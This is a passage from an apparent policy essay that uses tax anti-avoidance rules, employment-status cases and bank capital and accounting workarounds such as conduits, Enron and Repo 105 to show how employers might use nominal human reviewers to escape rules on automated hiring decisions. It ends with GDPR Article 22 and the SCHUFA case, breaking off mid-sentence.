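American courts, by contrast, looked at the purpose of a transaction from the start. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to get shares worth about $133,000 out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and called this a corporate reorganisation, which was taxed more lightly. The Supreme Court agreed in 1935 that she had followed the statutory steps, but held that the statute did not cover a reorganisation with no business purpose.

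Lower courts developed this into the economic substance doctrine, but disagreed about whether a taxpayer had to show a real economic effect, a real purpose, or both. Congress required both in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, in each case apart from federal income tax effects. A taxpayer who fails this test owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. National Law Review's *Codification of the Common Law "Economic Substance Doctrine"* (2010) calls this a strict liability penalty, which means good faith and a lawyer's opinion are no defence. Some advisers feared that the statute would catch ordinary business, but Jensen (2010), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, judged many of these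 fears overstated.

Codification probably explains little of the decline in American tax shelters, because the decline came first. Before 2003 the tax authority had won four and lost five of the best-known shelter cases. It then began to win steadily, after Senate hearings had embarrassed the big accounting firms and prosecutors had charged some of the people involved. The penalty does address a weakness in earlier enforcement, however. Many shelter participants settled for the tax they owed plus modest interest, so trying a shelter had cost them little more than fees. An employer using a nominal reviewer would similarly risk little if the worst outcome were an order to give applicants proper notice in future.

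Tiley and Jensen, in *The Control of Avoidance* (2006, first published in 1998), thought that nobody in the United States would have attempted the schemes in the Ramsay line of cases. That is some evidence of deterrence, but they also found that Congress and the tax authority were increasingly relying on rules aimed at particular transactions, so the doctrine was not controlling avoidance by itself.

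### What firms do when substance is the way out

Firms can respond to a requirement for substance by meeting it as cheaply as possible. The best evidence comes from rules on controlled foreign companies, which make a parent company pay tax at home on the interest, royalties and similar income of its subsidiaries in low-tax countries. In Cadbury Schweppes (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that member states could apply such rules within the European Economic Area only to wholly artificial arrangements. A subsidiary with real staff, premises and equipment is therefore exempt, much as a decision with a real reviewer falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

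Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, measured how multinationals responded. They first compared multinationals based in the 11 EU countries that already had such rules, and so had to add the exemption, with those based in 17 countries that had none. After the ruling, the first group placed a 28% larger share of its new subsidiaries in low-tax countries, an increase of about 3.7 percentage points. This finding is only suggestive, because the effect appeared almost entirely in 2006 and the number of new low-tax subsidiaries did not rise significantly.

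Gschossmann and Pfrang's second, more telling test uses a 2016 directive that introduced both the rules and the exemption in countries that had lacked them. Low-tax subsidiaries of the newly affected groups raised their personnel costs by 6.8% relative to subsidiaries that already faced such rules. Their headcount rose by only 2.9%, or about two people each, and not in every version of the analysis. Their investment in fixed assets did not rise. Subsidiaries in higher-tax countries cut employment by 3.0% and personnel costs by 3.9%. The groups seem to have moved people, or just reported labour costs, to subsidiaries that needed them to qualify for the exemption. Gschossmann and Pfrang could not observe whether any subsidiary met the legal test or directly separate real changes from reporting changes.

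Similarly, an employer that needs "meaningful" human involvement can add training certificates, a job title and a record of logins at less cost than giving each file more attention. The tax result suggests that many firms would start with the cheaper measures, especially if the law didn't specify the combination required.

### General anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, lets a tax authority disregard an arrangement even when no specific rule forbids it. New Zealand's, enacted in 1879, seems to have been the first. According to Duff, Australia's rule requires a sole or dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit, while Canada's also requires a misuse or abuse of the tax provisions.

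Britain adopted its general anti-abuse rule in 2013. The rule applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and are "abusive", meaning that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. HMRC, the UK tax authority, must show that nobody could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, so persuading a judge that it was unreasonable isn't enough. An independent panel gives an opinion first, and the court must take that opinion into account. The test protects taxpayers in honest disputes but reaches only extreme cases. A similar test for human review would probably catch someone who approves 380 unread items in one click, but miss many hurried reviews.

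Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, compared firms before and after their countries enacted or strengthened such a rule, using firms in other countries over the same period as a comparison. Avoidance fell significantly, and it fell most among firms that had avoided the most tax. In a working version of the study, effective tax rates (tax expense as a share of pre-tax profit) rose by two percentage points or more. The effect was strongest in countries where the taxpayer, rather than the tax authority as in Britain, has to prove that an arrangement is legitimate. This lends some support to Colorado's draft presumption, which also puts the burden of proof on the firm.

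The main weakness of studies of this kind is that governments often pass a GAAR during a wider campaign against avoidance, which makes it impossible to fully separate the effects of the two. For example, *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 firms from 2006 to 2010. Avoidance fell after a GAAR took effect in 2008, but China had consolidated its tax law at the same time.

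A GAAR also depends on judges who are willing to use it. In Australia, a student named Cridland bought an interest in a farming trust that entitled him to one dollar a year. He then claimed the income averaging available to farmers, to spread his later salary over his poorer student years. The High Court allowed it, despite the country's GAAR. Sir Garfield Barwick, then Chief Justice, thought that Parliament had to state tax liabilities with "unambiguous clarity" and had little patience with a rule that did not. Parliament wrote a more detailed GAAR in 1981.

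### The rule-of-law objection

Barwick's complaint is one form of an old objection. People can plan their lives only if they can find out what the law requires, and they can learn little from a GAAR except that some lawful-looking arrangements will fail. Every rule has a clear core and a doubtful edge, but Prebble and Prebble concede that a GAAR arguably has no clear core. They compare it with a 1935 Danzig decree, modelled on Nazi law, that criminalised acts that offended "sound popular feeling". They also set out a version of the objection drawn from the philosopher Friedrich Hayek, which is that people caught by a GAAR never had the chance to choose whether to come under it, as they would with a law they knew in advance.

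Prebble and Prebble defend general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) even though they accept that GAARs breach the rule of law. When tax rules are precise, taxpayers can arrange their affairs to fit the exact terms. In Challenge Corporation, a New Zealand case, the law let companies share losses if they were in common ownership at the end of the tax year, so a profitable company bought a subsidiary that had already made its losses and claimed them. Avoidance is also unfair in itself, because people in the same economic position pay different amounts of tax.

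They also doubt that GAARs deter legitimate business. One of them repeatedly asked meetings of tax professionals for an example of a sensible transaction that a client had dropped for fear of the rule, and nobody gave one. This is weak evidence, since advisers may not discuss their clients' abandoned plans at such meetings, but it puts some burden of proof on those who say the harm is serious.

Freedman (2004), in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, argues that certainty is the wrong standard for a statutory anti-avoidance principle, because no system that can deal with avoidance will be certain. She sees the choice as between judges who stretch ordinary interpretation without clear authority and judges who apply a principle that Parliament has enacted. In her view, enacting a principle makes the law more legitimate even if it remains vague.

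The strength of the vagueness objection against rules on automated decisions depends on the consequences of breaking them. Applying a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) takes property from the taxpayer, which is why the demand for certainty is strongest in tax and criminal law. An employer that fails to show that its recruiter's click counted as human involvement may only have to tell applicants about the software and hear their appeals. A vague rule is easier to defend when it leads to those duties than when it leads to a large fine.

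### Making schemes visible

Britain has required promoters to report certain schemes to HMRC since 2004. The regime, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), uses "hallmarks", or features that avoidance schemes tend to have. A promoter must disclose a scheme if it has a hallmark and a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits. If there is no promoter, the user must disclose it. HMRC can then warn users or ask for a change in the law. Later reforms also let it demand the disputed tax at once.

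According to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), the tax lost each year to schemes sold to individuals fell from an estimated £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to around £0.5 billion. Most large businesses and reputable advisers have left the market, and 20 to 30 promoters remain. But these are HMRC's own illustrative estimates, there is no comparison group, and Britain introduced its general anti-abuse rule and several other measures in the same period. Disclosures have declined, which could mean that there is less avoidance or that promoters are disclosing less of it. HMRC reports that promoters redesign their schemes to avoid the hallmarks that trigger disclosure, or rely on weak arguments that the hallmarks don't apply.

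Researchers have better data on country-by-country reporting, under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million report their activities in each country to tax authorities. Hugger (2019) compared firms that had to report with firms that did not and found that effective tax rates rose by about one percentage point. Total tax payments did not rise, perhaps because the firms reduced their activity. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) compared firms just above the threshold with firms just below it and found an increase of five to six percentage points. Nearly all of the increase came from moderately aggressive firms, while the most aggressive firms with affiliates in tax havens changed little.

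The larger figure calls for some caution. Hugger also found an unusual number of firms just below the €750 million line after the reform, which suggests that some had kept their revenue down to avoid reporting. If firms choose their side of the line, the two groups are no longer comparable. Firms near the revenue threshold for California's rules on automated decisions may also be tempted to keep their revenue down.

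Publicity seems to reduce tax avoidance less than reporting to an authority does. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) examined the EU's 2021 announcement that large multinationals would have to publish their country reports. It found no overall change in the tax that listed European firms paid relative to profits through 2023, though rates rose in energy, utilities and real estate. After Britain made large businesses publish their tax strategies in 2016, firms published more text, much of it boilerplate, without significantly reducing avoidance. Firms using AI could easily publish a statement that "a trained person reviews every application" without improving their reviews. A requirement to give a regulator the number of rejections and the hours spent reviewing them would be harder to meet with boilerplate.

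### The substitute who never came

The closest parallel to the nominal reviewer comes from employment law, where status also affects tax. In Britain, employees have rights to a minimum wage, paid holiday and protection from unfair dismissal. Workers, an intermediate category, have the first two but not the third. People genuinely in business for themselves have almost none of these rights. Employees and workers must agree to do the work personally, so a contract that lets someone send a substitute can take that person outside both categories.

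In Express & Echo v Tanton (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a driver could not be an employee because his contract let him send another driver in his place. Firms could therefore try to keep workers from being classed as employees by adding similar clauses to their contracts. In 2007 a senior employment judge, Sir Patrick Elias, warned that "armies of lawyers" would insert such clauses as a matter of form, even where they bore no relation to how people worked.

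Autoclenz v Belcher (2011) concerned 20 people who cleaned cars for Autoclenz. Their contracts described them as self-employed subcontractors who could send substitutes and did not have to accept work. In practice, they turned up each day, worked to the company's specifications at rates it set, and had to give notice if they could not come. Under an older doctrine, a court could disregard a written term as a sham only if both sides had meant to mislead others. That test made little sense for the cleaners, who had signed whatever terms the company gave them. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal should instead decide what the parties had really agreed, treating the written contract as only part of the evidence and taking account of their unequal bargaining power. It upheld the finding that the cleaners were employees.

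In Uber v Aslam (2021), Uber's documents presented it as a booking agent for drivers who made their own contracts with passengers. But Uber set the fares, controlled the terms and could log drivers out for refusing too many trips. The Supreme Court held that the drivers were workers. It went further than in Autoclenz by starting from the purpose of the statute rather than the contract. The court reasoned that Parliament had passed the law to protect people in a weak position, and that letting the stronger party decide whether the law applied through its own drafting would defeat that purpose.

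A reviewer's power to override software can resemble the car cleaners' right to send a substitute. Both powers exist on paper and can take a firm outside a protective law, and in the worst cases nobody uses them. After Autoclenz, it is useful to ask what would have happened if someone had tried. A manager might have sent the substitute home. A recruiter who reversed forty rejections might have missed her daily target, or had to justify each reversal in writing when approval took one click.

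A right that is rarely used can still be genuine, however. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided that Deliveroo's food couriers were outside the employment relationship that European human rights law requires for collective bargaining rights. Few couriers used substitutes, but the tribunal had found that they had a genuine and almost unrestricted right to do so, which Deliveroo did not police. Likewise, a reviewer who rarely overrides an AI system may still have a real power to disagree with it.

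The comparison is limited because the car cleaners in Autoclenz knew how they worked and could describe it to a tribunal, whereas a rejected applicant has never seen the recruiter's screen. The applicant also made no agreement about the review, so a court has no true terms to look for. The reasoning in Uber fits the applicant's case better, because it depends on the purpose of the protective law and on who controls the paperwork. The law also developed slowly. Twelve years passed between Tanton and Autoclenz, and the Uber drivers waited about five years for a final ruling.

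### Measuring avoidance without a tax bill

Tax researchers can study avoidance on a large scale because firms report profits and taxes every year, but their estimates vary widely. *More Is Not Always Better* (Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, 2026), a review of the EU's anti-avoidance rules, describes an estimate that profit shifting cost the United States $77 billion to $111 billion in 2012. The estimate fell to about $11 billion when other researchers corrected it for profits counted twice or in the wrong place. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the British accountants' body ICAEW, reports that HMRC revised its estimate of all the tax it failed to collect in 2023–24 from 5.3% to 6% of the total due.

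Automated decisions have no equivalent of the effective tax rate. The only way to find out how many of the 380 rejections a proper review would have reversed is to carry out that review. The tax studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of firms' responses than for their size. They suggest that firms will meet substance requirements as cheaply as they can, cluster below thresholds, and behave better when they carry the burden of proof. They cannot show how many employers would use a nominal reviewer, or how carefully a real one would examine decisions.

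The tax evidence gives some reason for caution about repeatedly patching rules. Koch and colleagues conclude that the EU's rules have reduced particular kinds of profit shifting, but that the extra revenue looks small beside the growth in complexity and compliance costs. This comparison is possible because both sides can be measured largely in money. In hiring, a regulator could add up what employers spend on reviewers and records, but would have no comparable figure for the value of a fair hearing.

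Delay also matters more than it does in tax, where an authority that wins after ten years can still collect the tax with interest. If a court rules for the Rotterdam applicant after ten years, it may award her damages, but someone else will have held the supervisor's job in the meantime.

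## Evidence from bank capital and accounting rules

Tax researchers usually have to infer how much a scheme changed a company's real position. Researchers could observe this more directly for banks during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when assets that banks had moved off their balance sheets lost value and someone had to bear the losses.

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is money that shareholders have put in or that the bank has kept from past profits. Basel I, an international standard, set a minimum capital requirement of 8% of a bank's assets, with safer assets counting for less. A bank with $100 of ordinary business loans needed $8 of capital and could borrow the other $92. If borrowers failed to repay $5, shareholders bore the loss and depositors lost nothing. Banks tend to want less capital than regulators think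 safe, because capital costs them more than borrowing does and a failing bank harms people it never has to compensate.

### Conduits that kept the risk at the bank

Before 2007, large banks set up separate companies called conduits to hold loans and securities. A conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt, known as asset-backed commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. Its assets typically lasted three to five years and its paper 30 days or less, so it constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. Investors were willing to buy the paper because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

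*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains how the wording of that promise determined the capital requirement. A bank that gave a credit guarantee had to pay even if the assets defaulted, and regulators required as much capital as if it had kept the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators, and most European ones, assumed that this guarantee covered a temporary shortage of buyers and not bad loans, so they required no capital.

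Banks then defined "default" so that an asset would almost never meet the definition before investors' paper matured. A rated asset usually counted as in default only after a rating agency downgraded it below investment grade, and most assets started with the top rating. Half the outstanding paper was due within 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could wait for their paper to mature and collect from the bank.

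The table shows the arithmetic for $100 of ordinary loans under the American rules. The yearly figures use Acharya and colleagues' assumptions that capital costs five percentage points more than debt and that a conduit earns about 10 cents a year per $100. The last two rows apply if the guarantee works as the banks designed it.

| | Held directly | Guaranteed conduit, before 2004 | Guaranteed conduit, after July 2004 |
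|---|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $8.00 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Extra yearly cost of that capital | $0.40 | $0 | $0.04 |
| Yearly profit or loss | –$0.30 | $0.10 | $0.06 |
| Bank's loss if the loans lose $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Part of that loss beyond the required capital | $0 | $5.00 | $4.20 |

The bank loses $5 in every column. The conduit makes money only because of the capital rule, since the same assets would have cost the bank 30 cents a year with full capital. Acharya and colleagues therefore think a full capital charge would probably have stopped banks from setting up conduits, even though $8 of capital would not have covered the worst losses.

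Several findings support the view that banks were avoiding the capital rule and not just looking for cheap funding. Banks with less equity relative to their assets had more paper with liquidity guarantees. There was no such relationship for credit guarantees, which protected investors almost identically but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required equal capital for assets inside and outside a conduit, banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small comparison group, but the timing in the United States also supports this view. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the authorities began reconsidering the rules, and began growing rapidly again in late 2004, after regulators had settled on a charge of a tenth of the normal one. Worldwide, commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to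 $900 billion in July 2007.

In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the conduits' paper. The American market shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost between roughly $2 billion and $5 billion. Nobody published loss rates for the conduits' assets, so these rough estimates assume rates of 5% and 15%. The evidence on who bore the losses is much firmer. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank with $1.3 billion of capital, had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper and needed a bailout on 17 August.

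In the same study, conduit activity was only weakly related to the official capital ratio, because banks were using conduits to keep that ratio up. It was much more strongly related to the cruder ratio of equity to total assets, which banks weren't managing as closely. If regulators made the override rate an official test of meaningful human review, employers could manage it in the same way, and it would soon become a worse measure of how recruiters worked.

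### Enron and the three per cent

The conduits resembled structures that had already brought down Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. A company normally has to consolidate a business it controls, which means including that business's assets and debts in its own accounts. Enron avoided this by using special-purpose entities, which are companies created for a narrow task. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, Enron could leave an entity out of its accounts only if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk throughout. Debt could fund the other 97%.

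Enron did not always meet even that requirement. In 1997 it needed a new partner to buy a Californian pension fund's stake in a joint venture, or the venture's debts would appear in Enron's accounts. It helped an employee set up a partnership called Chewco to buy the stake, failed to find an outside investor and financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Enron left the venture out of its accounts anyway. This was non-compliance, and the precise threshold made it easy to prove. When Enron corrected its treatment of Chewco and another entity in 2001, its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 fell by $508 million, about a fifth, and its reported debt for each of those years rose by more than $560 million.

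The Raptors, a later group of entities, show the threshold's limits. They agreed to compensate Enron for falls in the value of its investments, and a partnership run by Enron's own chief financial officer supplied the outside equity. But the Raptors held mainly Enron shares and contracts for them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The transactions produced $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Powers and colleagues concluded that no real economic risk had moved. Their accounting advisers also thought the accounting treatment improper, but a 3% investment is little evidence of who bears the losses on the rest.

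On 17 January 2003, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued an interpretation called FIN 46, ending a project that had begun after Enron's disclosures, according to Ellis (2003), in *FASB Interpretation No. 46*. Its logic, according to a 2006 presentation published by the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, was that when votes do not show who controls an entity, accountants should look for whoever stands to gain or lose from it. Under the revised version, a party that would absorb most of an entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected returns had to consolidate it. If those were different parties, the one absorbing most of the losses had to consolidate the entity, as the Journal of Accountancy noted. If nobody had a majority of either, nobody consolidated it, according to a lawyers' discussion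 in Project Finance's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*.

This was a function-based rule, and banks found a way around it within a year. Expected loss, the chance of a default multiplied by the resulting loss, was tiny for highly rated assets because defaults had been rare. Suppose a bank's model predicts an average loss of ten cents on $100 of conduit assets. The bank pays an outside investor to bear the first ten cents of any loss. That investor carries most of the expected loss, so the bank can leave the conduit out of its accounts. If the assets lose $5, the investor loses ten cents and the bank loses $4.90.

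Thirteen banks reported restructuring their conduits to avoid the accounting rule FIN 46. Banks did this by selling "expected loss notes". Acharya and colleagues cite an industry estimate that these notes amounted to about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured conduits with about $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

The FASB changed the test again in 2009. *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) acknowledges that a majority of votes may not identify the party with a controlling interest. Under the new test, a company consolidates an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's performance and could bear losses or receive benefits that are significant to the entity. A bank that runs the conduit and guarantees everything else can no longer avoid consolidation by selling ten cents'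 worth of notes. The new test leaves more room for argument because accountants must judge what counts as significant instead of calculating a majority.

Better accounting rules did not always lead to better capital rules. In July 2004 American bank regulators let banks leave conduits out of their risk-weighted assets even if FIN 46 required them on the balance sheet. Most European regulators did much the same when new international standards brought conduits back into European banks' accounts. The American regulators withdrew their exemption only after the crisis. Similarly, a good definition of meaningful human involvement in one law on automated decisions could fail if a related law kept a weaker one.

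### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, found an accounting threshold that let it report borrowing as a sale. Investment banks routinely borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over bonds for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. A repo looks like a sale but is a loan secured on the bonds, and banks normally report it as a loan.

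Valukas (2010) describes the exception in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, an investigation for the bankruptcy court. Under the accounting standard, a bank that had promised to buy its bonds back kept control of them only if it held enough cash to replace substantially all of them if the other side failed to return them. The standard's guidance clearly treated ordinary repos, in which the cash was worth about 98% of the bonds, as borrowing. Lehman accepted worse terms to make its balance sheet look better, handing over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 in cash, compared with about $102 in an ordinary repo. It then argued that $100 was too little to replace the bonds, so it had given up control and made a sale.

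In a simplified example, a firm has $1,000 of assets and $50 of equity, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20. Just before the quarter ends, it delivers $105 of bonds for $100 in cash, which it uses to repay other debts. It replaces the bonds on its balance sheet with a $5 asset for its right to get them back. Its reported assets fall to $900 and its leverage to 18. A week or so later, it borrows again to buy back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 20.

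Lehman's actual figures, measured as net assets divided by tangible equity, were:

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 in use | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditors had treated a change of 0.1 in its leverage ratio as significant. Investors were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage, and Lehman could not sell many of its property assets without large losses. It could have borrowed against the same securities more cheaply with an ordinary repo, but one manager trying to meet a target wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Valukas (2011) told the Senate that the transactions' sole purpose was to make Lehman's published balance sheets look better.

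Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a true sale. No American firm would give one, so it obtained an opinion under English law and sent bonds from its American businesses through London. The arrangement combined jurisdictional and categorical arbitrage. It also suggests that professional constraints in one country may not be enough, since Lehman responded to the refusals by going to another.

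Senior staff knew how the transactions looked and set internal rules to limit their swings. The amount outstanding during the month was supposed to stay at about 80% of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure that the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas found no convincing business explanation for the rules, except that they would have kept the quarter-end peaks from standing out, and Lehman didn't follow them anyway.

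He did not decide whether Lehman had complied with the accounting standard. He concluded that, even if it had, there was enough evidence to support a claim that its reports were misleading, because it had disclosed none of this. A broad duty not to mislead investors therefore covered conduct that the precise rule may have allowed, but he reached this conclusion only after Lehman had failed.

The FASB corrected the rule in 2011 by dropping the test of whether a firm has enough cash to replace its bonds. FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011) sets out the change, and Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Rules for Lehman-like Repo Agreements* connects it to Lehman. If a firm has both the right and the obligation to buy back substantially the same bonds at a fixed price before they mature, it has kept control of them and must report a loan.

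The revised test is more formal than the old one, because it depends on the contract and not on the firm's practical ability to perform it. It works because Lehman could not have dropped its promise to buy the bonds back without really selling them. The words "before they mature" still excluded repos that ended on the day the bonds matured. The board closed that gap in 2014, as CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reported, and required new disclosures where a firm sells an asset but keeps substantially all the exposure to its returns.

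### When banks measured their own risk

Basel I required banks to hold the same percentage of capital against every ordinary business loan, however risky the borrower. Its successor, Basel II, let banks that had their regulator's approval estimate each borrower's chance of default and use that estimate to set the capital requirement. The change was meant to tie capital more closely to actual risk, but it also let a bank reduce its requirement by lowering its estimates.

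In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) studied German banks, which adopted the new approach at different times. They found that the estimates of default rates that banks reported to their regulator were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. For example, if a bank predicted that 20 of every 1,000 borrowers would default, 25 to 30 did.

Behn and colleagues found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet carried lower risk weights. The approach began shortly before the financial crisis, so even honest forecasts might have been too low, but a recession alone does not easily explain why the loans that performed worse had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risks that the regulatory estimates missed.

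Behn and colleagues document that large banks gained most from the reform, as their capital charges fell and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the approach. In a later summary, they report that overall credit risk rose, contrary to the reform's aim, and argue for simpler, more transparent rules.

The weakness here was that the regulated firm did the measuring. The AI Act's exemption and California's test for reviewers also rely heavily on what the firm assesses or records. A bank regulator can eventually compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but an employer that estimates how often its software influences a decision will rarely face such a check.

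Basel III, the standards that followed the crisis, kept the models but limited how far banks could use them to lower their capital requirements. Once fully in force, its "output floor" will stop a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. The floor limits how much a bank gains from a low estimate without anyone having to prove that the estimate was dishonest.

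### The leverage ratio and the last day of the quarter

Basel III also introduced an international leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, which are broadly its assets plus certain commitments. If a bank used its models to calculate that $100 of loans needed $1.50 of capital, it would still need $3.

There is fair evidence that a measure as crude as the leverage ratio is useful. Acharya and colleagues cite research which found that leverage ratios predicted bank share prices in the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did. They also point to European government bonds, which had a risk weight of zero. When some of the governments got into trouble in 2009 and 2010, the risk-weighted ratio still left out banks' holdings of these bonds, while the leverage ratio at least included them.

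But a backstop can be only as good as its definition of total assets. American banks already had to meet a leverage test before the crisis, and expected loss notes helped them keep conduits out of the calculation. Continental European banks often reported the newer leverage ratio using figures from the last day of each quarter, so they could cut their repo business for a few days and then resume it. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, called this window dressing unacceptable in 2018 and later told large banks to disclose figures based on daily averages as well. American regulators already used daily averages for assets on the balance sheet, so banks there had much less to gain from a brief cut.

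Unlike Lehman, which never really gave up control of its bonds, a bank that lends less at the end of a quarter really has a smaller balance sheet that day. It satisfies the function-based rule but defeats the rule's purpose by choosing when to lend less. Similarly, if a regulator inspected recruiters' work every March, an employer could arrange careful reviews in March. Inspecting cases drawn at random from the whole year would be harder to prepare for.

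The leverage ratio has drawbacks too. Because it treats government bonds and risky loans alike, a bank constrained by it has reason to give up the safer business first. In November 2025 American regulators loosened the version for the largest banks because they wanted it to be a backstop, not the main constraint on holding and trading government debt. A rule on automated decisions that ignored differences in risk could have a similar effect. If a tool that checks for a driving licence brought the same duties as one that ranks applicants by personality, employers might stop using the harmless one.

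### Where the risk stayed

In the conduits, the Raptors and Repo 105, firms separated legal responsibility for an asset from the risk of losing money on it. The conduit owned the loans while the bank stood to lose on them. Lehman's counterparties briefly held title to bonds, but Lehman kept the gains and losses. The internal models were different because the banks kept both the loans and the risk, and misjudged how large the risk was.

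In an automated decision, the corresponding separation is between what determines the outcome and who formally makes the decision. The software ranks the Rotterdam applicant 57th, and the rejection carries the recruiter's name. An employer could separate the two further by buying its scores from another company.

The repairs suggest that a rule should depend on a feature that firms cannot easily give up. FIN 46 depended on a share of expected losses that a bank could sell for almost nothing. The 2011 repo rule depended on the promise to buy the securities back, which Lehman had needed. An employer can add a signature, a training certificate or a few overrides and keep the benefit of its software. It cannot so easily stop using the score to eliminate 380 people, because that saves it the work of reading their applications. A duty that depended on this elimination would be difficult to escape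 without changing how the employer treats applicants.

The comparison with banking is also weak because influence over a decision can't be divided the way loan losses can. An accountant can in principle find out who bears the most of the losses on $100 of loans, because the shares add up to the total. But if a recruiter and a software score both point towards rejection, each might have been enough alone, so no calculation can assign, say, 60% of the decision to the software.

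Banks also deal with investors who have money at stake and can read the contracts. In August 2007, money market funds withdrew faster from conduits with weak guarantees, which gave researchers independent evidence of where the risk lay. Rejected job applicants cannot provide this kind of evidence because they never see the recruiter's screen.

The most important difference is that banks could be hurt by the risk they kept. When the conduits failed, the banks had to cover the losses, and shareholders could see them. A nominal human review, by contrast, mostly harms the applicant. An employer that wrongly rejects her may lose a good supervisor, but it will probably never find out, and no crisis will force it to count its mistakes.

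## How regulators and courts have read "solely automated"

No crisis will force employers to count their mistakes, so applicants depend on regulators and courts to tell real reviewers from nominal ones. In the EU, much depends on how they interpret the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the article, read literally, doesn't cover a decision if any person takes part in it.

### The dispute over "solely"

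In a 2017 article on whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi wrote that even nominal human involvement might be enough to escape Article 22, and they considered this a weakness in the law. The drafting history gives this literal reading some support. The European Parliament had proposed covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text kept only "solely".

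The EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in guidelines they adopted the same year and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so the article still applies if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

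The drafting history doesn't necessarily contradict the guidelines. By dropping "predominantly", legislators left out decisions in which software did most of the work and a person did the rest, but they may still have meant to cover decisions in which the person did nothing except click. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, so in 2018 a firm could still hope that a judge would read "solely" literally.

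National regulators have since described what makes human review token. In 2019 the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In its 2025 draft on human intervention, the Dutch authority added that reviewers must use their power to overrule when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

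### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

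SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse agreed, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that this defence would leave her unable to get an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic because it had made no decision, and the lender, which might have to, generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

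The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), takes Article 22's three conditions in turn:

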